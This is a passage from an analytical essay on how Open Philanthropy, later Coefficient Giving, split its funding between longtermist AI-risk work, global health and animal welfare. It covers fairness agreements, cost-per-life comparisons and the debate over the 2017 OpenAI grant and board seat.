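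In one example of how this could work, each side starts with $50 million, and the risk is equally likely to turn out to be 20% or 2%. A given sum removes the same fraction of the risk in either case, so a longtermist's dollar does ten times as much good if the risk is 20%. A near-termist's dollar does the same amount of good in both cases. The two sides agree that the longtermists will have $60 million if the risk is high and $35 million if it is low. The longtermists thus give up $15 million in the low-risk case in return for an extra $10 million in the high-risk case, where each dollar does ten times as much good. The near-termists end up with either $40 million or $65 million, an average of $52.5 million. If their returns are logarithmic, this is slightly better for them than a guaranteed $50 million.

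Such a deal works only if the two sides make it before they know the risk, which they had not done. So Karnofsky proposed honouring the deal they would have made before anyone had studied global catastrophic risks, and called this a fairness agreement. Under it, longtermist buckets get more money if the risks now look larger than a person could reasonably have expected back then, and near-termist buckets get more if the risks look smaller.

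Under this rule, the longtermists' share depends on how the risk compares with what an uninformed person would have guessed. A risk of 10% means more money for them if the guess would have been 1%, and less if it would have been 30%. There is no record of what people would have expected when they knew almost nothing, so the guess can't be checked. Dworkin's objection to imaginary contracts applies here as well. Still, someone who thinks AI has turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous can use a fairness agreement to argue for a larger share without first persuading anyone that future generations matter enormously.

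Karnofsky mentioned other ways of reaching a fair division and had not settled on one:

- Minimax relative concession looks for the split in which whoever gives up the most, compared with what they could have hoped for, gives up as little as possible.
- Variance normalisation rescales each worldview's scores so that they are equally spread out before anyone adds them up, which stops a worldview from winning just because its numbers are bigger.
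- A funder could also allow for what other donors do. If two worldviews were equally appealing and 99% of the world's philanthropy already followed one of them, the other would deserve a disproportionate share.

That last idea favours AI risk, which very few other philanthropists were funding at the time.

Some money would go to purposes that nobody would choose for their direct effects under any of the three worldviews. Karnofsky wanted a strong programme in scientific research, with top scientists as advisers, so that Open Philanthropy could recognise promising work for any of its causes and build relationships with more donors. He wanted a programme in public policy for similar reasons. He thought Open Philanthropy might need to spend about $20 million a year in some policy causes to be a major funder that could attract the best staff and grantees. He was inclined to keep funding criminal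 justice reform at its existing level for several years, partly because it could show results fairly soon.

To combine all this, interested staff members would each write down their preferred division of the money and discuss their disagreements. They might enter their credences and other judgements in a shared spreadsheet, much as GiveWell's staff do when they estimate cost-effectiveness, and look at the median answers. Tuna and Moskovitz would then make the final decision. Karnofsky also wanted budgets to change gradually, especially when they were being cut, because specialists and grantees need to plan ahead.

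### Half for the future and a tenth for plain charity

Karnofsky expected to recommend at least 50% of all available capital for the longtermist buckets, but he warned that this could easily change. Because the figure referred to total capital rather than yearly grants, Open Philanthropy could spend much less than half of its yearly grants on the long-term future and save the rest of the longtermist capital for later.

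He reached this figure despite his own doubts. His intuition was that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway matters far more than making it more likely that many happy people will exist. But he put the chance that he would eventually change his mind at "easily over 10%", and he might then conclude that preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times what a simple count of lives saved today would suggest. Under the default approach, a 10% chance of a trillionfold difference would outweigh any ordinary cause 100 billion to one. Half the capital, though a large share by normal standards, was much less than that calculation would justify.

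The idea of fairness agreements supported the same conclusion. Karnofsky argued that if Open Philanthropy was right about AI, people had an unusually good opportunity to affect the long-run future, and other philanthropists were largely ignoring it. Both of these made the opportunities better than someone might have expected beforehand.

He expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for policy and scientific research, for at least the next five years or so. Farm animal welfare would get a substantial allocation, no smaller than its existing one, but he did not know whether it would grow.

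About 10% of capital would go to what he called "straightforward charity", meaning giving that plainly comes from a desire to help less fortunate people and whose benefits a donor can estimate without exotic or speculative claims. In practice this meant GiveWell's recommendations. The human-centred bucket might not fund such giving, because careful reasoning about how to help people alive today could lead to very unconventional grants, including some on catastrophic risks.

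Karnofsky said he had no fully satisfying explanation of why this mattered. He wanted to be a good person by many ethical standards, and he would not feel like one if he gave nothing to known, outstanding ways of helping people in need in order to save money for speculative work on AI. His best attempt at an argument was that he tended to trust people more when he saw them make a real sacrifice clearly meant to help others. He thought a version of himself who had never studied AI risk would instinctively distrust him if he made no such sacrifice.

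The other board members, Berger, Hassenfeld, Tuna and Moskovitz, shared the intuition but mostly not this reasoning. Karnofsky thought they would probably agree that, without some straightforward charity, they would worry more about deceiving themselves, especially since much of their other work had become ambitious. This is a sensible worry for people whose largest bets may show no results for decades, but it doesn't lead to any particular number. Karnofsky felt that less than 1% would clearly be too little and more than 50% clearly too much if other giving seemed likely to do far more good. The 10% was a minimum that Open Philanthropy would top up if the other buckets did not reach it.

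He divided the 10% in half. One half would be 5% of each year's giving, because a person has to keep giving to stay generous. The other half was 5% of all capital, to be spent whenever it would do the most good. GiveWell could spend this second half over anywhere from five years to more than 50, and it chose a pace near the fast end. After subtracting other support for GiveWell's work and rounding, Open Philanthropy arrived at $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017.

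### From three buckets to two portfolios

A year later, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the January 2018 post still described the organisation's views accurately. The organisation had decided for the time being to keep more money in reserve instead of expanding its budgets. He expected to recommend large sums for longtermist work, but it had fewer projects ready to fund than near-termist work did.

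Staff also began "worldview investigations" of the debatable beliefs on which the division depended. These were harder than expected, because most of the questions spanned several academic fields and didn't fit the methods of any one of them. In 2018, Karnofsky had hoped to complete papers within a year on population ethics (how to value the creation of new people) and on how large a future civilisation might be. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the team had since narrowed its work to whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. The team gave this forecast more attention than the moral disagreement on which the buckets were based.

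The same review stated that Open Philanthropy needed one plan for dividing capital between longtermist and near-termist giving, and two more for choosing causes within each. Berger was leading the near-termist plan, and new staff were looking for causes that could beat GiveWell's top charities. When Berger became co-chief executive in 2021, Karnofsky announced that the organisation would call the near-termist side "Global Health and Wellbeing". Open Philanthropy's website listed farm animal welfare as part of this side. The three buckets had in effect become two portfolios, and the choice between humans and animals fell within one of them.

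The split between the portfolios had practical consequences after FTX collapsed, when Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much to raise its bar for funding. Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* that staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, sorted them into tiers, and asked how far down the list they could fund without using up the longtermist money too soon. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year makes the money last roughly 20 years, and spending 5.5% makes it last about 50.

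Karnofsky assumed, conservatively, that longtermist work would eventually get 30–50% of all available funding, though he said a review then under way might raise its share above 50%. It had received about 30% of the funding allocated up to the end of 2022. A 50% share would support two-thirds more spending each year than a 30% share. Under Karnofsky's conservative assumption, about 55% of the longtermist money that Open Philanthropy had granted in the previous 18 months would have met the new standard.

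Karnofsky said that it would be better in theory to estimate how much each grant reduced the probability of an existential catastrophe per dollar. He had tried this and seen others try, but the results were never convincing enough to override more informal judgement. So although everyone working within the longtermist bucket accepted the same broad goal, it had a budget and a ranking but no numerical benchmark that its staff trusted.

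*Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger 2023) listed the division of funding between the portfolios as something to reconsider that year. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving has published final weights, its credence in each worldview, the values of X and Y in any deal, or the share of capital that each bucket ended up with.

### Equal returns, within limits

Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. Science, which Karnofsky had funded mainly for practical reasons, is now a separate worldview. The organisation says it generally divides resources by how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that this will not do the most good by any single standard, and says it has no "precise formula". Its current account of the policy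 does not mention deals or fairness agreements, which the 2018 procedure used to decide when to move money after the funder learned something new. Coefficient Giving still says it might choose differently if one worldview came to look overwhelmingly better.

In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote that the organisation had historically aimed for equal marginal returns "within and sometimes across" causes. Applied across every cause, this would be the default approach that Karnofsky rejected in 2018. The word "sometimes" leaves room for buckets, but Berger did not explain when staff compare returns across causes. He acknowledged that in some budget decisions, one worldview's gain was still another's loss. With nearly every fund's budget rising in 2026, he wanted staff to think less about the marginal dollar and more about creating ambitious new projects.

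The method is easier to see within global health. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase from $175 million. The organisation expected much more money to be available in future, so it halved the standard that its own global health and wellbeing grants had to meet. A health grant now qualified if it saved a year of healthy life for $100, which was roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell still required 6. GiveWell's weakest grants were therefore doing more good per dollar than Coefficient Giving's weakest grants, and moving money to GiveWell would narrow the gap.

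Little of the reasoning behind straightforward charity remained. Berger saw GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as "a modestly valuable additional form of worldview diversification". Otis Reid, who leads the global health and wellbeing work, thought the comparison of returns already accounted for the merits of these grants.

The donors' wishes also mattered. The commitments in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) brought the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. Reid wrote that the increase came mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz's long-standing wish to spend faster. Beliefs about AI had also affected the global health budget. Coefficient Giving reasoned in July that safe AI development could make the world so much richer that poor people would need less help later, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner.

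Outsiders can try to infer the weights from the grants, but this has become harder. In 2026, Dalva asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether Coefficient Giving published an overview of its yearly giving. Another user replied that it had done so under its former name, Open Philanthropy, but now featured only selected grants on the pages of its individual funds.

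## The case for putting most of the money into AI risk

Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within a few decades, and that grants can make this less likely, will wish that every dollar Open Philanthropy gave to malaria nets or hen welfare had gone to AI risk instead. The dilution objection to worldview diversification is that dividing the money left the most important cause with far less than it could have had.

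### Who makes the argument

Few rationalists have made the case in these terms. When Open Philanthropy published its plan for dividing capital in January 2018, Raemon (2018) shared it on LessWrong in *OpenPhil's "Update on Cause Prioritization / Worldview Diversification"*, which got 13 points and no comments. A November 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which got 538 points, attacked the division of the near-termist money but argued that most of that money should go to animal welfare.

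The best-known rationalist critics have other complaints. Yudkowsky argues that people at Open Philanthropy thought powerful AI was further off and less dangerous than it was, and that these beliefs controlled the funding. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the overall effect of Open Philanthropy's actions has been bad, and anyone who thinks a funder's grants do harm has no reason to want five times as many.

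Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, comes closer to making this case. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, says that giving to causes other than existential risk is usually a "moral parliament maneuver", meaning that people give each of their moral views a say instead of calculating which cause does the most good. He later added that effective altruists were spending more on global health than on animals and AI risk combined. But he was mostly discussing how to explain AI risk to outsiders. He asked whether the movement should put 100% of its money into AI risk but did not answer.

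### Dickens against spreading the money

Michael Dickens, an effective altruist who writes about how to choose between causes, set out a much fuller version in 2016, before Karnofsky's essay on worldview diversification. He began with Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice and land use reform, which he believed did far less good in expectation than its grants for animals and global catastrophic risks. He concluded that a very large donor should pick a few causes, or perhaps just one.

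The most obvious objection was diminishing returns. Dickens thought Open Philanthropy could spend about $200 million a year. AI safety research was then receiving less than $10 million a year from all funders, while the US government spent about $6 billion on biosecurity. In a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the median respondent thought superintelligent AI was more than twice as likely as pandemics to cause human extinction. If the two problems were about equally hard, AI safety deserved billions too, and Open Philanthropy could have spent its entire budget on it without running out of good opportunities.

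The logarithmic rule that Open Philanthropy later used as its default supports Dickens. Suppose that when AI safety was getting $10 million a year, the next dollar did 100 times as much good there as in criminal justice reform. Under the rule, yearly spending on AI safety would have to reach $1 billion before the next dollar did equal good in both, which is five times what Dickens thought Open Philanthropy could spend on everything.

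Dickens also compared criminal justice grants with campaigns to free hens from cages. Open Philanthropy roughly calculated that one strong criminal justice grant prevented a year in prison for every $29, and estimated that cage-free campaigns prevented 38 to 250 years of caging per dollar. To prefer the prison grant, a donor would have to think that sparing a person a year in prison was at least 1,100 times as good as sparing a hen a year in a cage, or about 7,200 times on the higher estimate. Dickens thought this implausible, and would have put $100 million a year into animals before making any criminal justice grants. He ranked animals and catastrophic risks together at the top, so his argument does not by itself favor AI. He said only that the next dollar probably did more good in AI safety than in helping wild animals.

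He was less sympathetic to hedging. He argued that a donor who wants to do as much good as possible has no reason to accept less expected good for a better chance of doing at least some. In his view, the expected-value calculation should include doubt about whether anyone can reduce extinction risk, and if AI work still comes out ahead, it should get the next dollar.

Dickens found moral uncertainty harder to deal with. He relied on the philosopher Peter Singer's principle that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them, and he saw no good argument for discounting animals or future people. He also considered a donor who is 90% sure that all generations matter equally and 10% sure that only the present one matters. If the donor divided the money in proportion to these credences, an option Karnofsky would also consider in 2018, a tenth would go to the second view. Dickens had doubts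 about this method, but pointed out that even if it were right, it would justify only a small share for causes that help only the present generation.

Several readers answered that working in many causes would teach the staff more and let them change direction later. Dickens agreed that small programmes might be worth keeping for this purpose, but worried that, at $5 million a year for each secondary cause, they could easily take a quarter to a half of a $200 million budget, along with staff time that the best causes needed.

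Karnofsky replied in the discussion that he thought their biggest disagreement was over confidence. He said that if he and his colleagues were as sure as Dickens about which causes were best, they would act much more as Dickens suggested. He was also "highly skeptical" that they could recommend even $50 million of reasonably effective AI grants in the following year. Dickens accepted that such grants were not readily available, but thought that committing money would attract people who could use it. Karnofsky expected this to be slow and unpredictable.

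Dickens also denied that he needed to be so confident. He said that even a slight preference for one cause is enough if that cause can absorb all the money in the long run. This is correct as a point about expected value, though he conceded that a donor with only a slight preference has more reason to keep the option of switching. Karnofsky's December 2016 essay addressed confidence by capping the weight of uncertain arguments. Without that cap, the ratios of 100 or 1,000 that Dickens had in mind leave almost nothing for other causes, as the ten-worldview calculation showed.

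### What the argument assumes

To conclude from Dickens's general argument that most of the money should go to AI risk, a donor has to believe that an AI catastrophe is likely enough and near enough, that money reduces the risk, that other causes are far less valuable, that there is no need to hedge, and that nobody can make up for a delay.

The case does not require a probability of AI catastrophe anywhere near as high as Yudkowsky's. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, cite Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, which he reached by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it would end in catastrophe. They also cite a survey of machine learning researchers whose median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment.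 If such a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, a 5% chance of it would amount to 400 million expected deaths. Malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, would take more than 600 years to kill as many.

The size of a problem doesn't show whether money would help solve it, and the argument is weakest on this point. Nobody has measured the effect of AI safety spending on the risk of catastrophe. Researchers can count papers, trained specialists and defects found in models, but they can only guess how much any of these changes the probability of extinction, and the existing estimates consist almost entirely of such guesses.

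Other causes look orders of magnitude less valuable than AI risk mainly because the comparison counts future generations. Some people argue instead that a safe and powerful AI would cure malaria and end factory farming anyway. That may be true, but if it takes five years, about 3 million people will die of malaria in the meantime. The same reasoning would also suggest leaving AI safety to future AI.

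Short timelines also lower the value of saving lives in other ways, because a child saved from malaria might die in an AI catastrophe a few years later. *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?* proposes recalculating GiveWell's figures to allow for this. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is modest unless the danger is extreme. Suppose a saved child would otherwise live another 60 years. With a 10% chance that everyone dies in ten years, the expected gain falls to 55 years. With a 90% chance it falls to 15, so a pessimist should value malaria nets at a quarter of the usual figure, which makes AI work look only four times better by comparison.

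Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy had recommended diversification, a form of hedging, only to large funders. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, which a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote in a personal capacity in 2024, urges individuals who are worried about AI to concentrate their giving there. It compares this to choosing one career instead of several part-time jobs. It adds that a whole society working on a single problem would be a terrible idea, and that diversification makes more sense for a budget as large as Open Philanthropy's. Dickens later said that $200 million a year was still small next to the problem. By 2025, Coefficient Giving was directing over $1 billion a year, which makes the comparison with an individual less apt.

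Delay matters because much of Karnofsky's case for spreading the money depends on the funder having time to use what it learns. If the next ten years are the decisive period for AI, money that arrives later is useless. But a child's death from malaria while the funder decides is also an irreversible loss, so the argument from delay holds only if the AI money would have prevented a larger loss.

### Counting only people alive today

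Much of the resistance to the dilution objection comes from people who doubt that unborn generations should count for so much. Alexander's answer is that the case for prioritizing AI risk does not depend on future generations. He cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and 50% by 2052. On that forecast, a person under about 50 has a purely selfish reason to worry. He thought longtermists and careful short-termists would rarely disagree in practice about what to fund.

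Alexander had to invent a case to show how a longtermist and someone who counts only present people could disagree. A donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people alive. If poverty is 10% as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only present people, but a longtermist strongly prefers to remove the risk of war. Alexander doubted that anyone would ever be offered the first option.

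He also estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through charities of the kind GiveWell recommends. He thought that $30 million spent on existential risk could probably buy a much better chance than that.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that its four leading programmes have saved lives at average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. With 8 billion people alive, spending the same sum on AI risk would save as many in expectation if it cut the probability of everyone's death by 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000. Across GiveWell's whole range, the required cut is between about 0.0023 and 0.0036 points. The sum is realistic, since according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, the organisation had sent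 roughly $1 billion through GiveWell in total by the time its 2026 allocation stood at $175 million.

The argument is attractive because a threshold of one in 40,000 sounds low, but it's much harder to say whether spending $1 billion would meet it.

The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, compared the cost of saving a life through work on AI risk, global health and animal welfare. He took an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%, and assumed that the spending would last 30 years and that the 1% was a share of the existing risk. With Ord's figure of 10% for that risk, $3 billion would cut it by 0.1 percentage points, saving 8 million lives in expectation at $375 each. His similarly rough estimates for the alternatives were $4,500 a life for GiveWell-style global health work and $450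 for the equivalent of a human life for animal welfare.

Lifland estimated that AI work is 12 times as good as global health work for people alive today, and hardly better than helping animals. He meant this to show that the case for strongly prioritizing existential risk probably depends on counting future people. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold difference was within the margin of error for estimates this fragile.

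Benjamin Todd (2022), a founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed with most of this in a comment on Lifland's post. He thought it might be possible to cut existential risk by one percentage point for $10 billion, which would save lives about 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's charities could. But he expected other donors and governments to spend tens or hundreds of billions on the problem over the coming decades. New donations would add to that total, and the next percentage point might cost $100 billion or more, so he thought a strict near-termist could easily prefer malaria nets. Making existential risk the top priority, in his view, would probably require valuing future generations 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. Lifland was less sure that the early opportunities in AI safety were the best, because the field had not yet settled on its basic methods and it was unclear whether its work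 had done more good than harm.

Shulman had argued for years that governments should spend on catastrophic risks for the sake of their own citizens, and his paper with Thornley applies the argument to the United States. They consider a ten-year programme on AI, pandemics and nuclear war that costs less than $400 billion, and assume it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 79% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the programme's cost.

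This argument is good for a government but weaker for a philanthropist. A test that values a life at $7 million is 1,400 times as easy to pass as one that values it at $5,000. Lifland made the same objection to Shulman's earlier version, arguing that a donor who can help anyone in the world should compare AI work with the best alternative anywhere. With 5 billion deaths counted worldwide, Shulman and Thornley's programme costs $80,000 per life saved. They consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more reasonable, which lowers the cost to $16,000, still about three times GiveWell's $5,000.

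These estimates can be put on one scale, with the whole world's lives counted in each:

| Estimate | Cut in risk per $1 billion (percentage points) | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, the next percentage point of existential risk | 0.1 | $125 |
| Lifland, AI risk | 0.033 | $375 |
| Todd, the percentage point after that | 0.01 or less | $1,250 or more |
| Needed to match global health at $5,000 a life | 0.0025 | $5,000 |
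| Shulman and Thornley, more reasonable assumption | 0.00125 | $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious assumption | 0.00025 | $80,000 |

The highest and lowest rows differ by a factor of 400, and the break-even point lies between them. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious numbers for a very large programme, so their rows probably understate what a well-chosen AI grant can do. But nobody can narrow the range by collecting data, the way GiveWell can check whether nets prevent malaria.

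Dickens accepted that weak evidence should lower an estimate. He thought cage-free campaigns looked 10,000 times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people, but reduced this to perhaps 100 times because the numbers were so uncertain. The same hundredfold reduction would turn Lifland's advantage for AI into a roughly eightfold advantage for global health. It would do little to weaken the longtermist case, because the stakes there are so much larger. A donor who funds AI work without counting future people therefore has to trust rough estimates of what AI grants achieve much more than a longtermist does.

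Some of the people now alive will also have died of other causes before an AI catastrophe comes. Another reader of Lifland's post pointed out that a risk spread over a century falls more and more on people not yet born, and that the people alive today who survive until then will have fewer years left to lose. This matters much less if the catastrophe comes early, so short timelines strengthen the present-generation case in particular. The same strict rule weakens the case for helping animals more, because farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, and few of the hens that benefit from a campaign exist when the donor pays for it. Karnofsky's near-termists, who count good done over the next 50 years, would include those hens.

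### Grants that make things worse

AI safety funding could increase the danger from AI, for instance by helping companies build more capable systems, whereas malaria nets may go unused but are unlikely to make malaria worse. Some of the objections to Open Philanthropy's grantees rest on this risk that safety funding could do harm.

Even a moderate chance that the grants do harm greatly reduces their expected benefit. If $1 billion has a 54% chance of lowering the risk by Lifland's 0.033 points and a 46% chance of raising it by the same amount, it lowers the risk by about 0.0027 points on average, which is barely enough to match global health. At 53% to 47%, global health is the better use of the money. A donor who makes this argument must therefore believe that AI is dangerous and also be fairly confident that the grants help.

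A campaign that tells people to fear for their own lives could also backfire. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, replied to Alexander that people who care only about the present generation might decide the risk is worth taking, because a safe AI could benefit them by, for example, greatly extending their lives, and so they would want AI sooner. A longtermist has more reason to wait, because a delay of some years would lose little of the value of the whole future.

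### Small chances and people dying now

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous value outweigh everything else. Shulman and Thornley raise a version of this problem against longtermism, writing that its argument "overshoots". If governments followed it, they would have to impose extreme burdens on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, and Shulman and Thornley think no democracy would accept that.

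If only present people count, no more than 8 billion lives are at stake, so $1 billion has to buy at least a one-in-40,000 chance of saving them. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, a one-in-5-million chance is enough. Alexander wrote that nobody could reliably calculate effects as small as one in a million. Lifland replied that some worthwhile actions must have effects that small, such as a single day's work by an average AI safety researcher.

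But with a one in 40,000 chance of success, the money would almost certainly save nobody from extinction, while the nets it could have bought would have saved about 200,000 people. Even on Lifland's much more hopeful estimate, the chance is one in 3,000. These are fair trades in terms of expected value, and Dickens would accept them. Berger has defended diversification as a way to bet on a demanding cause without betting everything on it.

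People who believe they owe something to those now dying may object for another reason. Contractualists judge an action by whether one could justify it to each affected person separately, without adding up small benefits to many people. By GiveWell's figures, nets cost about $6 each and save one life per $5,500 or so, which is about one life per 900 nets. Each net therefore protects its users far more than $1 billion of AI work at the break-even point, which reduces the risk to everyone on earth by one in 40,000. A contractualist who compares what each person stands to gain will choose the nets.

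But contractualism has trouble with small risks to many people. In a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's, a camper leaves broken glass in the woods and a child cuts a foot on it 20 years later. If only each individual's chance of injury matters, the camper had almost no reason to bury the glass, since no particular person was likely to step on it. Most people would say the camper should have buried it, and they might also say we should reduce a small risk to 8 billion people.

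### AI risk inside the near-termist budget

In his 2018 plan for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky acknowledged that near-termist standards alone might justify some work on catastrophic risks. He later wrote in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI risk would be worth focusing on even if it affected far fewer people than longtermists suppose, because the risk was so large and so neglected.

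That possibility threatens the division into buckets more than the longtermist argument does. Karnofsky could tell a longtermist that the near-termist money belongs to people with different values, but that doesn't answer someone who shares those values and finds that AI grants save living people at $375 each. By the bucket's own standard, the money should then go to AI until returns fall to the level of global health. The humans-only bucket and the longtermist one would fund much the same work, and only the animal bucket and the 10% for straightforward charity would clearly go to other work.

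Near-termists can still object on grounds of method to moving the rest of their money to AI. Karnofsky wrote that people hold the near-termist view partly because they distrust unusual conclusions drawn from speculation, and the figure of $375 a life is such a conclusion, since it rests on a guess about what $3 billion would achieve. A near-termist who trusts such estimates has good reason to move most of the money to AI, but one who wants evidence comparable to the trials behind malaria nets will leave it where it is, however dangerous AI may be.

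## The objection that AI money went to the wrong work

Critics who think Open Philanthropy gave its AI money to the wrong people would still object if its AI budget were larger. Some criticize its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Others object to what it stopped funding around 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several kinds of work that rationalists valued.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years, to OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership, and that it expected less benefit from the money itself.

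OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this arrangement. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. It also reasoned that safety researchers would need somewhere to work if companies overtook universities, and that a leading laboratory's involvement would make their subject more respectable. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend.

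Open Philanthropy expected the size of its $30 million grant to OpenAI to surprise readers. It reasoned that its AI work would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group working only on risk. OpenAI also had other backers, so the grant would not make it dependent on one funder. Seven months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, got $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017).

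Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy consulted its technical advisers before making the grant, so it relied partly on a group that included two OpenAI employees.

A month later, the rationalist blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the grant was a problem because it was such a small share of OpenAI's funding. By his count, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, but only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to have. If the money meant little to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. He worried that a year later,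 people deciding where to give would take the grant to mean that AI safety experts approved of OpenAI. If the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organisation that he thought increased the danger from AI.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, another rationalist blogger, replied that Hoffman had assumed a social manoeuvre without evidence. She argued that OpenAI already had famous founders, plenty of money and the recruits it wanted, so it was unclear why it would need the endorsement. She disclosed that she was friends with the person who most strongly linked the two organisations. But she understood why rationalists were resentful. They had suffered socially for worrying about AI early, and now the money was going to more presentable people who had dismissed the problem three years before. She thought their pain was real but almost entirely separate from the question of who would do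 more to prevent dangerous AI.

### Whether the grant sped up a race

Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". But Open Philanthropy made its grant more than a year after the launch, so it can be blamed only for what its money and name added.

Moskovitz thought Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had not sped things up. He all but dismissed the idea that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. Its original backers, including Elon Musk, might also have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down.

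Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the grant could have done harm even if OpenAI would have existed without it, because with less money OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms or run fewer experiments. One critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance of a breakthrough each time. On these invented figures, $30 million pays for 30 draws, which give a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. But a laboratory that can already afford 1,000 draws is almost certain to get one without the grant. The critic accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to much more money. It probably did, so Moskovitz's case on speed is fairly strong.

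Moskovitz's case on benefits is weaker. Open Philanthropy had justified the grant by the influence it would bring, but he could say only that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and encouraged the leadership to spend time on them. He added that legal reasons might limit what anyone could disclose, and that a board member's influence is hard to establish. Karnofsky was in a position to influence OpenAI because its board was small. When Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as a member alongside two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

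By 2021, several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers had left, including Amodei and Christiano. Karnofsky gave up his board seat that year, citing a conflict of interest because his wife had helped launch Anthropic. He endorsed Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, to replace him. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. One LessWrong commenter thought that the original grant was still defensible and that the serious mistake was letting the seat go.

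Berger himself raised a wider version of the charge in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. He reported the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that alarm about AI had helped create DeepMind and OpenAI, and said he had not seen effective altruists grapple with this. If Nielsen is right, the rationalists who raised the alarm share the responsibility with the later funders.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

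When Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of sub-causes in 2024, Berger announced the decision on the Effective Altruism Forum and apologised to the grantees who had lost support. He did not list the sub-causes, but he gave research on whether digital minds might matter morally as an example of a new field that his staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures would not fund. Readers pieced together the list from what grantees had heard. Open Philanthropy reopened some of the sub-causes to funding in October 2025.

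| Kind of work | Who reported the restriction | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral status of digital minds | Berger | Open again |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy | Wider range considered, case by case |
| Long-range strategy and futurism | Open Philanthropy, in the October update | Wider range considered, case by case |
| Rationalist community building | Habryka | No change announced |
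| Wild animals, and invertebrates such as farmed shrimp | A forum user | No change announced |
| Gene editing | The same forum user | No change announced |

The farm animal budget stayed the same after the cuts, and money that would have gone to shrimp went to other farm animals. One alarmed reader at first wrongly supposed that the cuts had moved money from animals to AI.

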